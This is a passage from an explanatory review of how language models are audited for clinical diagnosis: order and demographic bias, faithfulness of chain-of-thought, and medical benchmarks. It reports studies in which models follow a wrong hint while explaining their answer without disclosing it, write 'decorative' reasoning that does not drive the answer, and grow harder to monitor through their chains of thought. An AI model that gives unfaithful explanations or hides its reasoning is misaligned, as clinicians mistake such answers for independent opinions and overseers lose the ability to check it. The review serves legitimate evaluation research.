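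| Model | Regensburg: accuracy | Regensburg: diagnosed | Düsseldorf: accuracy | Düsseldorf: diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% → 62.4% | 51% → 61% | 70.8% → 79.7% | 54% → 69% |
| o3-pro | 75.2% → 51.5% | 60% → 72% | 72.4% → 79.4% | 59% → 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3% → 58.4% | 38% → 53% | 70.4% → 76.1% | 55% → 71% |

The swap made the models diagnose appendicitis more often in both places. This raised accuracy in Düsseldorf, where 76% of the children had appendicitis, and lowered it in Regensburg, where 43% did. An auditor who measured only accuracy in Düsseldorf might have concluded that the new order was better. However, a small language model had reworded the two versions separately, and about 3% of the facts in a checked sample were missing or wrong, so some of the change may come from altered facts rather than the order.

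The order of findings has a larger effect when they arrive one at a time, because a model can answer too early. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, revealed 1,050 cases step by step to nine open models, which could give a diagnosis at any point. Rearranging the early findings changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases. This was partly because the models often answered before seeing every finding, so the two orders gave them different information. But outcomes also differed when a model had seen enough evidence in both orders, even though its probabilities for the candidate diagnoses were nearly the same at that point.

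Newer models may be less sensitive to the order of evidence. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, order affected GPT-5.2's ratings of a defendant's guilt much less than GPT-4o's, but it still had an effect. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) reports that reversing the order of slices in medical scans changed 14.4% of GPT-5.4's answers on one task and 21.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

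### Swapping age, sex or ethnicity

An auditor can also change the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, keep everything else the same, and count how often the answer changes. This flip rate is easy to misread because a model's answers also vary when nothing changes. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran each of 16 invented cases through a model ten times, unchanged. The model's decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs, and in five other models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

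For a yes-or-no decision, they show that

expected flip rate = average instability + (difference in probability)².

Suppose a model recommends admission in 50% of runs when the patient is a man and 60% when the patient is a woman. Two runs disagree 49% of the time on average when the patient's sex stays the same, and 50% of the time when it changes. The ten-point disparity therefore raises the flip rate by only one percentage point.

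The direction of the changes is more informative. If the decision changes in 100 of 1,000 cases and 70 of those changes favour men, chance is very unlikely to explain the imbalance, because random changes would go each way about equally often. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, adds a control that replaces a name with another from the same gender and racial group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", so any change in the answer can't be due to gender or race.

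Many published results are hard to interpret without such a baseline. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an audit by Purkayastha and colleagues in which adding demographic details changed 20.3% of answers to exam questions. That is within the range of instability that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured with no changes. Omar and colleagues provide stronger evidence of bias. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, Omar's team varied 31 social and demographic labels across 1,000 emergency cases and found systematic differences in urgency, imaging and mental health referrals.

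Young and Matthews found little sign of bias in pain treatment, where doctors have often undertreated Black patients. They tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with patients of four races and both sexes. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others only implied them through a name. None of 1,386 comparisons across the models showed a significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. Pain ratings were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale.

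The evidence on opioids was weaker. In the first of their two studies, which covered four open models, Young and Matthews couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on them, the same white man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

A model that shows no racial bias in one task may still be biased on other attributes. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit that used patients' actual outcomes and found harmful changes in priority linked to age, homelessness and psychiatric history, but not to race.

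### Separating bias from legitimate use

A model can change its diagnosis in response to a patient's age, sex or ancestry without being biased, because these affect how common many diseases are. A good diagnostician includes them in the pretest probability, and a model that ignored them completely would be less accurate.

The simplest solution is to use cases where the attribute shouldn't matter. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), clinicians wrote cases where the patient's sex gave no information about the diagnosis, so a consistent difference between men and women would indicate bias. For other cases, Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend specifying in advance which differences are clinically defensible and in which direction. Otherwise, an auditor who sees a difference can usually find a medical excuse for it.

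A defensible difference can still be the wrong size. Suppose the odds of a disease are twice as high in men as in women, and the findings are equally informative in both sexes. If a woman with certain findings has a 20% probability of the disease, a man with the same findings should have a 33% probability. A model that gives the man 60% exaggerates a real difference, because it has raised the odds sixfold instead of twofold.

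Adding a decisive test result to a case can also reveal that a model is relying on a stereotype. Ancestry is relevant when a doctor first suspects sickle cell disease, because the disease is much more common in some populations. Once the case includes a reliable blood test that rules it out, changing the patient's ethnicity should have almost no effect on whether the model diagnoses it. Differences in treatment need a separate justification, because a disease being more common in one group is no reason to give two patients with the same broken leg different pain relief.

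## Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

Most models give reasons for a diagnosis, either in a short explanation within the answer or in a chain of thought before it. The earlier heart failure explanation was plausible, meaning that a knowledgeable reader would find it convincing, but it was not faithful, because it cited swollen ankles when the model had relied on a diuretic. The explanation "I chose pneumonia because option C is usually right" might faithfully describe how a model chose its answer, but no physician would accept the reasoning.

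Two general studies from 2023 supplied the main designs for testing faithfulness. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues added a cue that pushed a model towards a certain answer, such as example questions whose correct option was always the first, and checked whether the explanation mentioned the cue. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought short, reworded it or inserted a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever the chain contains, the chain probably didn't produce it.

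### Removing the evidence that a model quotes

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) adapted these ideas to three proprietary models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using text access alone. The models answered 100 MedQA exam questions and listed up to five reasoning steps, each with a phrase quoted from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only 10% to 12% of the time.

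Afolabi and colleagues removed text from the question, not from the model's written reasoning, so they measured whether the answer depended on a single finding. This can't support their conclusion that most of the reasoning steps did not drive the answers. In their printed example, a baby boy has recurrent infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together suggest a rare immune disorder called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A model that used all three clues could lose one and still reach the same diagnosis. Some deletions also removed little information. After the team blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the model could still read in the next sentence that the boy had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections.

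Deleting the quoted phrases lowered accuracy from 92% to 90% for GPT-5, from 89% to 84% for Gemini and from 86% to 78% for Claude, so on balance the phrases helped the models. (The main text reports a drop of only one point for Claude, but the detailed results imply eight.) The team takes it as a sign of unfaithful reasoning that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But the models had far more right answers to lose. For GPT-5, deletions changed 5% of the 92 right answers and corrected 31% of the 8 wrong ones, so about 4.6 right answers per hundred were lost and 2.5 gained. The team didn't report a control in which the models answered the unchanged questions again, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the changes in both directions.

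### Following a wrong hint

The second experiment gives clearer evidence of unfaithful explanations. The team added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same questions and asked the models for an answer with two to four sentences of reasoning. When the hint was right, all three models scored 99% or 100%. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned using the hint |
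|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Only the hint had changed, and most answers changed to match it. GPT-5 and Gemini nevertheless explained their answers without mentioning the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time, but it followed wrong hints about as often when it mentioned them (41 of 51) as when it didn't (39 of 49).

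The zeros are approximate, because a program searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint" and could have missed subtler mentions. The team also tested only the short explanations a user would see, and GPT-5's hidden reasoning may have discussed the hint.

Following the hint can be reasonable, because the prompt states as a fact that B is correct and whoever wrote the question might well know. A physician who tells a model that a biopsy showed cancer likewise expects it to accept the result. The problem is giving a medical argument for B without disclosing that the user suggested it, because a physician could mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

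These results give a rough estimate of how much such an opinion should raise a physician's confidence. GPT-5 agreed with every right hint and with 74% of the wrong ones, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.00 / 0.74 = 1.35. If a physician's suspicion has a 70% chance of being right, GPT-5's agreement raises that to only 76%. Without a hint, GPT-5 chose the right answer 91% of the time, so it would choose the physician's wrong answer at most 9% of the time. Its agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of at least 10 and raise the 70% to about 96%.

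A tentative suspicion would probably sway a model less than a flat statement that B is correct, so the loss in practice may be smaller. Even so, a physician who wants a second opinion should ask for the model's diagnosis before sharing a suspicion. An auditor can measure the effect by running each case with no suggestion, with a correct suggestion, and with an incorrect one.

A less direct cue had almost no effect. When the team showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always B, the models wrongly chose B on the next question in only 1% to 2% of cases. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but omitting a cue is evidence of unfaithfulness only if the cue changed the answer, and here it rarely did.

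### How readers judge the answers

Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the models' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer. On a five-point scale, physicians gave GPT-5 an average of 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49, but they rated the three almost the same for logical consistency, at 4.10, 4.06 and 4.02.

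Laypeople saw little difference between the models overall. They rated GPT-5 and Claude almost equally trustworthy (3.98 and 3.91). They found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, although physicians had rated those answers the least accurate.

The physicians could judge only the quality of the text, because they couldn't tell from an answer how the model had produced it. The same limit applies to any expert grading of a model's reasoning, yet the paper calls the physicians' ratings assessments of faithfulness. The panel was also small, and the raters agreed only moderately. Claude may have been at a disadvantage because the team limited its output to 300 tokens.

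### When the question changes but the reasoning does not

A much larger study, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, compares changes in the answer with changes in the written reasoning. Xu and colleagues edited exam questions by changing the patient's age or sex, negating a symptom or reversing a word such as "mild". They generated about 364,000 responses from 14 models: 11 open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

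One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide. The team then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different condition that affects people who live at high altitude for years. The model's new reasoning still discussed "acute mountain sickness", and it chose acetazolamide again.

For each edited question, Xu and colleagues recorded whether the new chain mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed. The table gives the results for 10,615 responses from the open models.

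| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The mountain sickness response belongs in the bottom left cell. The team calls the share of responses in this cell the chain-decoupling rate:

chain-decoupling rate = P(the chain does not mention the edit and the answer does not change).

Keeping the same answer was usually defensible, so the 72.9% rate is less damning than it sounds. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and did not agree for any of them that the correct answer had clearly changed. They judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of the questions. The criticism of the models therefore rests on what their written reasoning omitted.

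That omission matters in the mountain sickness example because the model explained the wrong condition. But if an edit changes a man with a broken wrist to a woman, a good explanation doesn't need to mention the patient's sex. The chain-decoupling rate counts both omissions as failures. A chain might also reflect an edit in different words, so the team had a language model judge whether each chain used the edited fact. The rate under this check was 74.3%, so paraphrasing is unlikely to explain the high rate, but the check doesn't separate harmful omissions from sensible ones.

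A low rate isn't necessarily good either. Meditron-7B had the lowest, at 25.6%, mainly because 52.5% of its responses changed the answer without mentioning the edit. Two other models wrote reasoning chains of only about 21 words, which left little room to mention anything. Without those two, the average rate was 68.5%.

Xu and colleagues also edited the chains directly by deleting steps, changing numbers or cutting the text short, then had the model continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models, including all three proprietary ones. In a separate test, the nine open models without special reasoning training were typically about as accurate when they answered directly as when they reasoned first. Both results suggest that these models didn't need the written reasoning to answer exam questions. However, the original question remained visible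 during the editing test, so a model could work out the answer again. Clinicians would want a model to detect a damaged step and recover.

The evidence on proprietary models is limited because the team saved only the models' answer letters, so it couldn't calculate a chain-decoupling rate for them. An auditor who saves the full responses could calculate the rate for any model that displays its reasoning, preferably after clinicians mark which edits a good explanation should mention.

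Telling GPT-4o-mini that its answer had to follow from its written steps didn't solve the problem. The share of answers that changed after clinically meaningful edits rose from 3.2% to 4.4%, but the share that changed after harmless edits also rose, from 1.2% to 2.5%. The model's answers became slightly less stable without becoming noticeably more responsive to the edits that mattered.

### Reasoning or deference to the user?

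When a model follows an edited explanation, its reasoning may be driving the answer, or the model may be deferring to text that someone gave it. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two possibilities by testing two open models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, on 1,000 questions each about radiology images. Their main results come from the roughly half of the questions that had a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no.

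Each model first answered a question and explained its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in the explanation so that it implied a different answer, for example by changing an enlarged heart to a normal one. In one test, the team gave the model the edited explanation as evidence in the prompt. In another, they inserted it where the model's own reasoning would be and had the model complete the answer. They also varied the label on the evidence but not its text. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that the edited explanation implied.

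| How the model received the edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence, with an instruction to rely on it | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As evidence, without that instruction | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| As a senior radiologist's note | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| As a medical student's note | 24.0% | 42.5% |
| As "your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |
| In place of its own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |

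Rewording an explanation without changing its clinical content altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the edited details. MedGemma followed the edited text nine percentage points less often without the instruction to rely on the evidence, so deference explains part of its behaviour. It also followed text attributed to a senior radiologist slightly more often than text attributed to a student. LLaVA-Med showed neither effect, but it followed the text far more often when the text replaced its own reasoning than when a label attributed the text to the model.

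Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both models use their stated reasoning on most of these questions. The experiment shows that text in that position can determine the answer, but not that the original reasoning produced the original answer. A model could arrive at "yes" as soon as it processes the image, write an explanation to match, and still answer "no" when someone replaces that explanation with one that supports "no".

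Differences in the edits probably explain much of the contrast with Xu and colleagues' results. Deleting a random step from a chain rarely makes it support another answer, whereas Bhowal and colleagues designed every edit to have that effect. Their models also had to answer immediately after the edited text, without any further reasoning.

How closely the answer followed the reasoning also depended on which detail was edited. When the edited text replaced the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med's answers followed 86.0% of edits to whether a finding was present but only 17.2% of edits that switched left and right. For MedGemma, the figures were 74.3% and 47.4%. The left-right results come from only 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, but they are a reason to test left-right edits separately, since confusing the two sides can lead to surgery on the wrong one.

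The replacement test requires control over what the model has already written, which the team had because the weights were open. Outsiders can usually run only the evidence version on a proprietary model. For LLaVA-Med, the evidence version would have given less than half the rate of the stronger replacement test.

### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Developers differ in how much of a proprietary model's reasoning they let outsiders see. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the options that developers documented in May 2026. OpenAI offered only the summaries described earlier. Anthropic offered full or summarized reasoning on some models, but its Fable and Mythos models omitted reasoning by default. Google displayed a model's thinking in its developer console.

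A summary of the model's hidden reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. Suppose a physician suggests pneumonia, and the hidden reasoning reads, "The user thinks it is pneumonia, so I'll go with that." If the summary mentions only the fever and cough, an auditor can't tell whether the hidden reasoning failed to acknowledge the suggestion or the summary omitted it. The auditor also can't edit the hidden reasoning and have the model continue from it. Testing the summary or the final explanation still matters because clinicians read it, but the result doesn't apply to the hidden reasoning.

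Hiding a model's chain of thought also removes useful evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that looking for misbehaviour in the chain can be far more effective than looking only at the model's actions and outputs. That work wasn't about diagnosis, but reading a medical model's chain could similarly reveal that the model had copied an earlier doctor's conclusion.

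The full chain of reasoning may become less informative as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied how training affects monitorability, meaning how much an observer can learn from a model's reasoning. They measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what their chains contain. Models that predicted text better after the first stage of training were also better at reasoning without a written chain. Some changes to model architecture also improved this ability. Later training by trial and reward, or on text from other models, could increase control over the chain.

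Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) supports this conclusion with results from the British government's tests of models before release. These indicate that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

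Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe Astra, a model OpenAI offers for healthcare, does less of its reasoning in visible text. If a model can recognise a disease without writing anything down, its explanation may omit every step that led to the diagnosis, even if every sentence is true. Written reasoning is more likely to matter when the model can't solve a problem without it, such as a long dosage calculation. None of these studies measured this on clinical cases, so an auditor would need to compare the model's accuracy with and without written reasoning on the task in question.

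### What a written explanation is still good for

An explanation that didn't produce the answer can still help a reader check it. Xu and colleagues call such a chain of reasoning "decorative" and accept that it may still be useful. In the mountain sickness example, the answer "acetazolamide" gave no sign of a problem, but a reader who saw "acute" in the explanation and "chronic" in the question would know that the model had misread the question.

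A clinician can check an explanation's claims about the patient against the record and its claims about medicine against a reference. Suppose a model advises against a scan with contrast dye because the patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is 2.4 mg/dL. If the recorded value is 1.2, the stated reason is wrong, whatever led the model to write it. The clinician has grounds to reconsider the advice, although it could still be right for another reason.

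What an explanation omits can also be informative. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) gives the example of a patient with a runny nose, sore throat, sneezing and low blood pressure who is diagnosed with the common cold. If the explanation covered only the first three symptoms, the clinician would see that the low blood pressure still had to be explained.

Sim and Chen argue that written reasoning helps clinicians resolve disagreements with a model, and that the resulting trust will lead to wider use and better patient outcomes. The first claim is plausible, but the second needs evidence from trials, because trust improves care only if people trust right answers more than wrong ones. In the forum experiment, laypeople gave similar ratings to models that physicians considered clearly different in accuracy.

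An auditor can test the explanation in the heart failure example by removing all the findings it cites at once and running the case again. If the model still diagnoses heart failure, something the explanation left out is enough to produce the diagnosis. Fact-checking the explanation wouldn't expose the shortcut, because the patient's ankles really are swollen.

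## How is the quality of diagnostic reasoning scored?

Medical exams are a weak test of diagnostic reasoning because each question supplies the relevant facts and usually lists the right answer among the options. A clinician also has to decide what to ask, keep several diseases in mind and order the right tests. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks that score these steps or grade a free-text answer against a list of criteria.

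Models do much worse on material from actual care than on medical exams. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) describes BRIDGE, a benchmark from the hospital group Mass General Brigham that uses health records, case reports and consultations. The best model scored 44.8%, whereas top models score about 92% on medical exams. The tasks differ too much for the gap to measure a lack of reasoning ability, but it does show that a hospital can't infer one score from the other.

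### Stepwise cases and a failure rate above 80%

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models answered questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous topics. Each question asked for every option that applied. Each model worked through every case three times, producing 16,254 responses in all.

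Failure rates often exceeded 80% for differential diagnosis and were lowest for final diagnosis. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early and aren't ready to advise patients unsupervised.

An answer counted as a failure unless it named every correct option and no incorrect one. Yet the same models had an overall accuracy of 81% to 90%, and they were only about 21 percentage points less accurate on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. These figures fit an 80% failure rate only if the accuracy measure gives partial credit, and the paper doesn't make clear whether it does.

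If a model judges each of a question's ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right in 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or 20%, of its attempts, so its failure rate is 80%. This rate counts a missed heart attack the same as a missed disease that hardly matters.

No clinicians took the test, and Rao and colleagues say they didn't design the study to compare models with people. We don't know whether physicians would have failed 80% of these questions or 30%, so the study can't support the paper's contrast between models that settle too early and clinicians who preserve uncertainty.

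The team also switched off web search and any optional reasoning setting, so the results may understate what the same models can do in a clinical product. A single medical student scored each response by matching its text to the answer options, so the team couldn't measure how often scorers would disagree.

The paper introduces a summary measure called PrIME-LLM. It plots a model's accuracy in the five kinds of question on a radar chart and divides the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies in order around the chart are *a*₁ to *a*₅, this works out as

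PrIME-LLM = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5.

A model with 90% accuracy throughout scores 0.81 on PrIME-LLM, so the score is roughly the square of accuracy. Squaring spreads the models' scores out, from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. PrIME-LLM and accuracy rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, although Rao and colleagues take the wider spread as a sign that PrIME-LLM reveals differences that accuracy obscures.

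The order of the axes also affects the combined score. A model with perfect accuracy on three kinds of question and 50% on the other two scores 0.65 if the two weak axes are next to each other on the chart and 0.60 if they aren't. The separate accuracies are more informative than the combined score.

### Revealing the evidence in stages

Since 1923, the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published clinicopathological conferences, in which an expert reasons aloud through a difficult case. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) turned 7,102 of these conferences into CPC-Bench, a benchmark with 47,648 questions. Its ten tasks include listing possible diagnoses, planning tests, finding the source of a medical claim and interpreting images.

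For 377 cases, the team revealed the findings one event at a time. After the first event, the correct diagnosis was on o3's list in 27% of cases and on GPT-4o's in 24%. By the fifth event, accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points for o3 and 15 for GPT-4o. Scoring only the final diagnosis wouldn't have shown that the two models started almost level and that o3 gained more from the additional evidence.

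Across all the text tasks, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 76% and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 71%. Dr. CaBot, the team's system, which adds a search of the medical literature to a reasoning model, scored 81%. Several tasks lack a comparison with a large group of physicians, and the conferences favour rare diseases, so these figures don't predict accuracy in a clinic.

Brodeur and colleagues used emergency records from a Boston hospital, a less polished test, to compare OpenAI's o1 with two attending physicians. Two other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing who had written them. According to epocrates, the version published in *Science* in April 2026 covers 76 patients. At triage, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the attending physicians.

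In all these tests, the researchers decide what the model gets to see. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) instead gave 32 models 20 complex blood cancer cases and made the models request information one item at a time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an overall accuracy of 68.1%.

On average, the models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, which included the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. However, 17% of the requests were invalid, and the software ended some cases after too many wrong requests, so the score partly reflects how well a model handles the test's interface.

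### Grading free-text answers with a rubric

A rubric breaks a good answer down into criteria that a grader can check one by one. For a patient with sudden weakness on one side of the body, a physician might write the criterion "tells the user to call emergency services now" and make it worth 10 points. Another criterion might deduct 5 points for recommending painkillers. If the positive criteria add up to 20 points and an answer earns 14 of them but loses 5, it scores 9/20, or 45%.

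OpenAI's HealthBench applies this method to 5,000 health conversations, using GPT-4.1 to grade against rubrics written by physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's judgements agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

The score depends heavily on which conversations and criteria OpenAI includes. In charts that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models, o3 scored 59.8% on the full benchmark, 31.6% on the subset of hard conversations and 92.8% on the criteria that at least two physicians had validated. GPT-4o scored 32.0%, 0% and 88.7%, and a developer could truthfully report any of these as its score.

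HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, covers clinicians' use of the models. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the benchmark's examples come from physicians who were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. The table shows the scores at launch, from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

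| Source of the answers | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | OpenAI | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 43.8 |
| Physicians | – | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 36.1 |

LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5 by July 2026, and describes the score as length-adjusted and following OpenAI's own scoring approach. Scores from another developer's setup may not be comparable. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models.

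The physicians had unlimited time and internet access, so haste can't explain their lower score. But a model earns points on a rubric by covering every criterion, and physicians may leave out what they consider obvious or unnecessary. The score supports the claim that a model's written answers are thorough by physicians' standards, but it doesn't measure the share of patients who would receive a correct diagnosis. An auditor should also test the product that clinicians will use, because there was an 11-point gap between GPT-5.4 alone and GPT-5.4 in the clinical product.

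### Harmful advice and omissions

A thorough answer can still include a dangerous recommendation or leave out a vital one. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures both errors. It starts with 100 de-identified written consultations in which doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice. Physicians selected ten changes to each case that shouldn't affect the right advice, which made 1,100 tasks including the originals.

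The rubrics cover 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (clearly inappropriate and severely harmful) to 9 (clearly appropriate and severely harmful to omit). The team counted an error as severe only if all three rated it as severe.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and consulting her oncologist, and the automated grader found no errors in its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested having the next infusion with precautions, and Wu and colleagues present this answer as the weaker one.

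In the 2026 revision of the study, the team tested 20 recent models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The systems' advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system's advice was better than none by this measure.

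These figures assume that a clinician follows the advice exactly and adds nothing to it, so they are not rates of injury. The grader often counted an action as omitted if the model had implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. The general models did better when the prompt asked for complete recommendations, so part of their omission rate came from brevity. An auditor should read the severe omissions before concluding that the model lacked the knowledge.

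The four clinical tools did better than the general models, with no statistically significant differences among the four. Mullie (2026), head of medical AI at Doximity, nevertheless presents the result as a win for Doximity in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*. In *Medicine*, an article for the news site heise, Dennstädt describes a different study, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which general models outperformed the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Because these results conflict, a hospital can't rely on a single ranking to choose between clinical tools and general models.

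### Language models as graders

Physicians can't read every answer when a benchmark has thousands of tasks and developers release models every few weeks, so most of these benchmarks use language models as graders. Wu and colleagues checked their grader against 1,410 labels from three physicians. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.804 between the grader and the physicians and 0.784 among the physicians. The grader only had to decide whether an answer included a specific action, which is easier than judging the quality of a whole answer.

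MedHELM, a much broader benchmark from Stanford, uses a jury of three models to rate free-text answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Its team worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 medical tasks, from diagnosis to billing. The version published in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) combines 37 sets of tests, 12 of which concern clinical decisions. Nine models took all 37.

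DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini tied for first, each winning 66% of its comparisons with other models. A win counts the same whatever the margin, so win rates can exaggerate small differences. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.75 and GPT-4o averaged 0.74, but GPT-4o won only 58% of its comparisons. The models averaged between 0.63 and 0.77 on clinical decisions and between 0.74 and 0.85 on writing clinical notes. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

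To validate the jury, clinicians rated 56 of the answers. The jury's agreement with them was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly higher than the 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025, preprint) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury, so the sample was too small to show that the jury was as good as a clinician. On clinical notes alone, the jury's agreement was only 0.31, compared with 0.46 among clinicians.

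The team also rescaled each rater's scores before comparing them, which removes differences in how strict the raters were. Agreement measured this way supports ranking models, but not claiming that an answer deserves four points out of five. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which different language models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042, where 0 is chance), even though each model was consistent with itself. An auditor who changes the grader may therefore get a different score for the same answers.

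A grader may also favour answers that resemble its own. Wu and colleagues checked for this by using graders from different companies. OpenAI's models still did best when models from Anthropic and Google did the grading, so simple favouritism is unlikely to explain their lead.

### Scoring the written reasoning

R-IDEA is a ten-point scale for how well a clinician documents a diagnosis. A response can earn up to four points for summarising the case and up to two each for giving a differential diagnosis, explaining the leading diagnosis and explaining the alternatives. Brodeur and colleagues used the scale to score responses to 20 teaching cases, each in four stages. OpenAI's o1-preview got a perfect score on 78 of its 80 responses, compared with 47 for GPT-4, 28 for attending physicians and 16 for residents.

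The two physicians who graded o1-preview agreed almost perfectly, but the model got full marks 98% of the time, so the scale can't measure further progress. A model can also get a perfect score without listing every dangerous disease. At triage, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or the physicians it was compared with.

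Braitsch and colleagues applied an adapted version of R-IDEA to the blood cancer cases. Of 1,008 assessments of 17 models, 91.1% scored at least 6, a proposed threshold for high-quality reasoning, but the best model's overall accuracy was only 68.1%. Models that wrote better reasoning tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56 between reasoning scores and accuracy, although the paper's summary describes the two as unrelated. The more cautious conclusion is that a high R-IDEA score doesn't make a particular diagnosis safe to trust. The scale also can't establish whether the explanation is faithful.

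In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) tried to measure the structure of the reasoning instead of grading its quality. Patel gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, 50 cases from the *New England Journal* conferences under three prompts. GPT-5.4 then converted each of the 750 explanations into a graph. The points in the graph are findings and diagnoses, and the links show how they relate, for example that a finding supports a diagnosis or counts against it.

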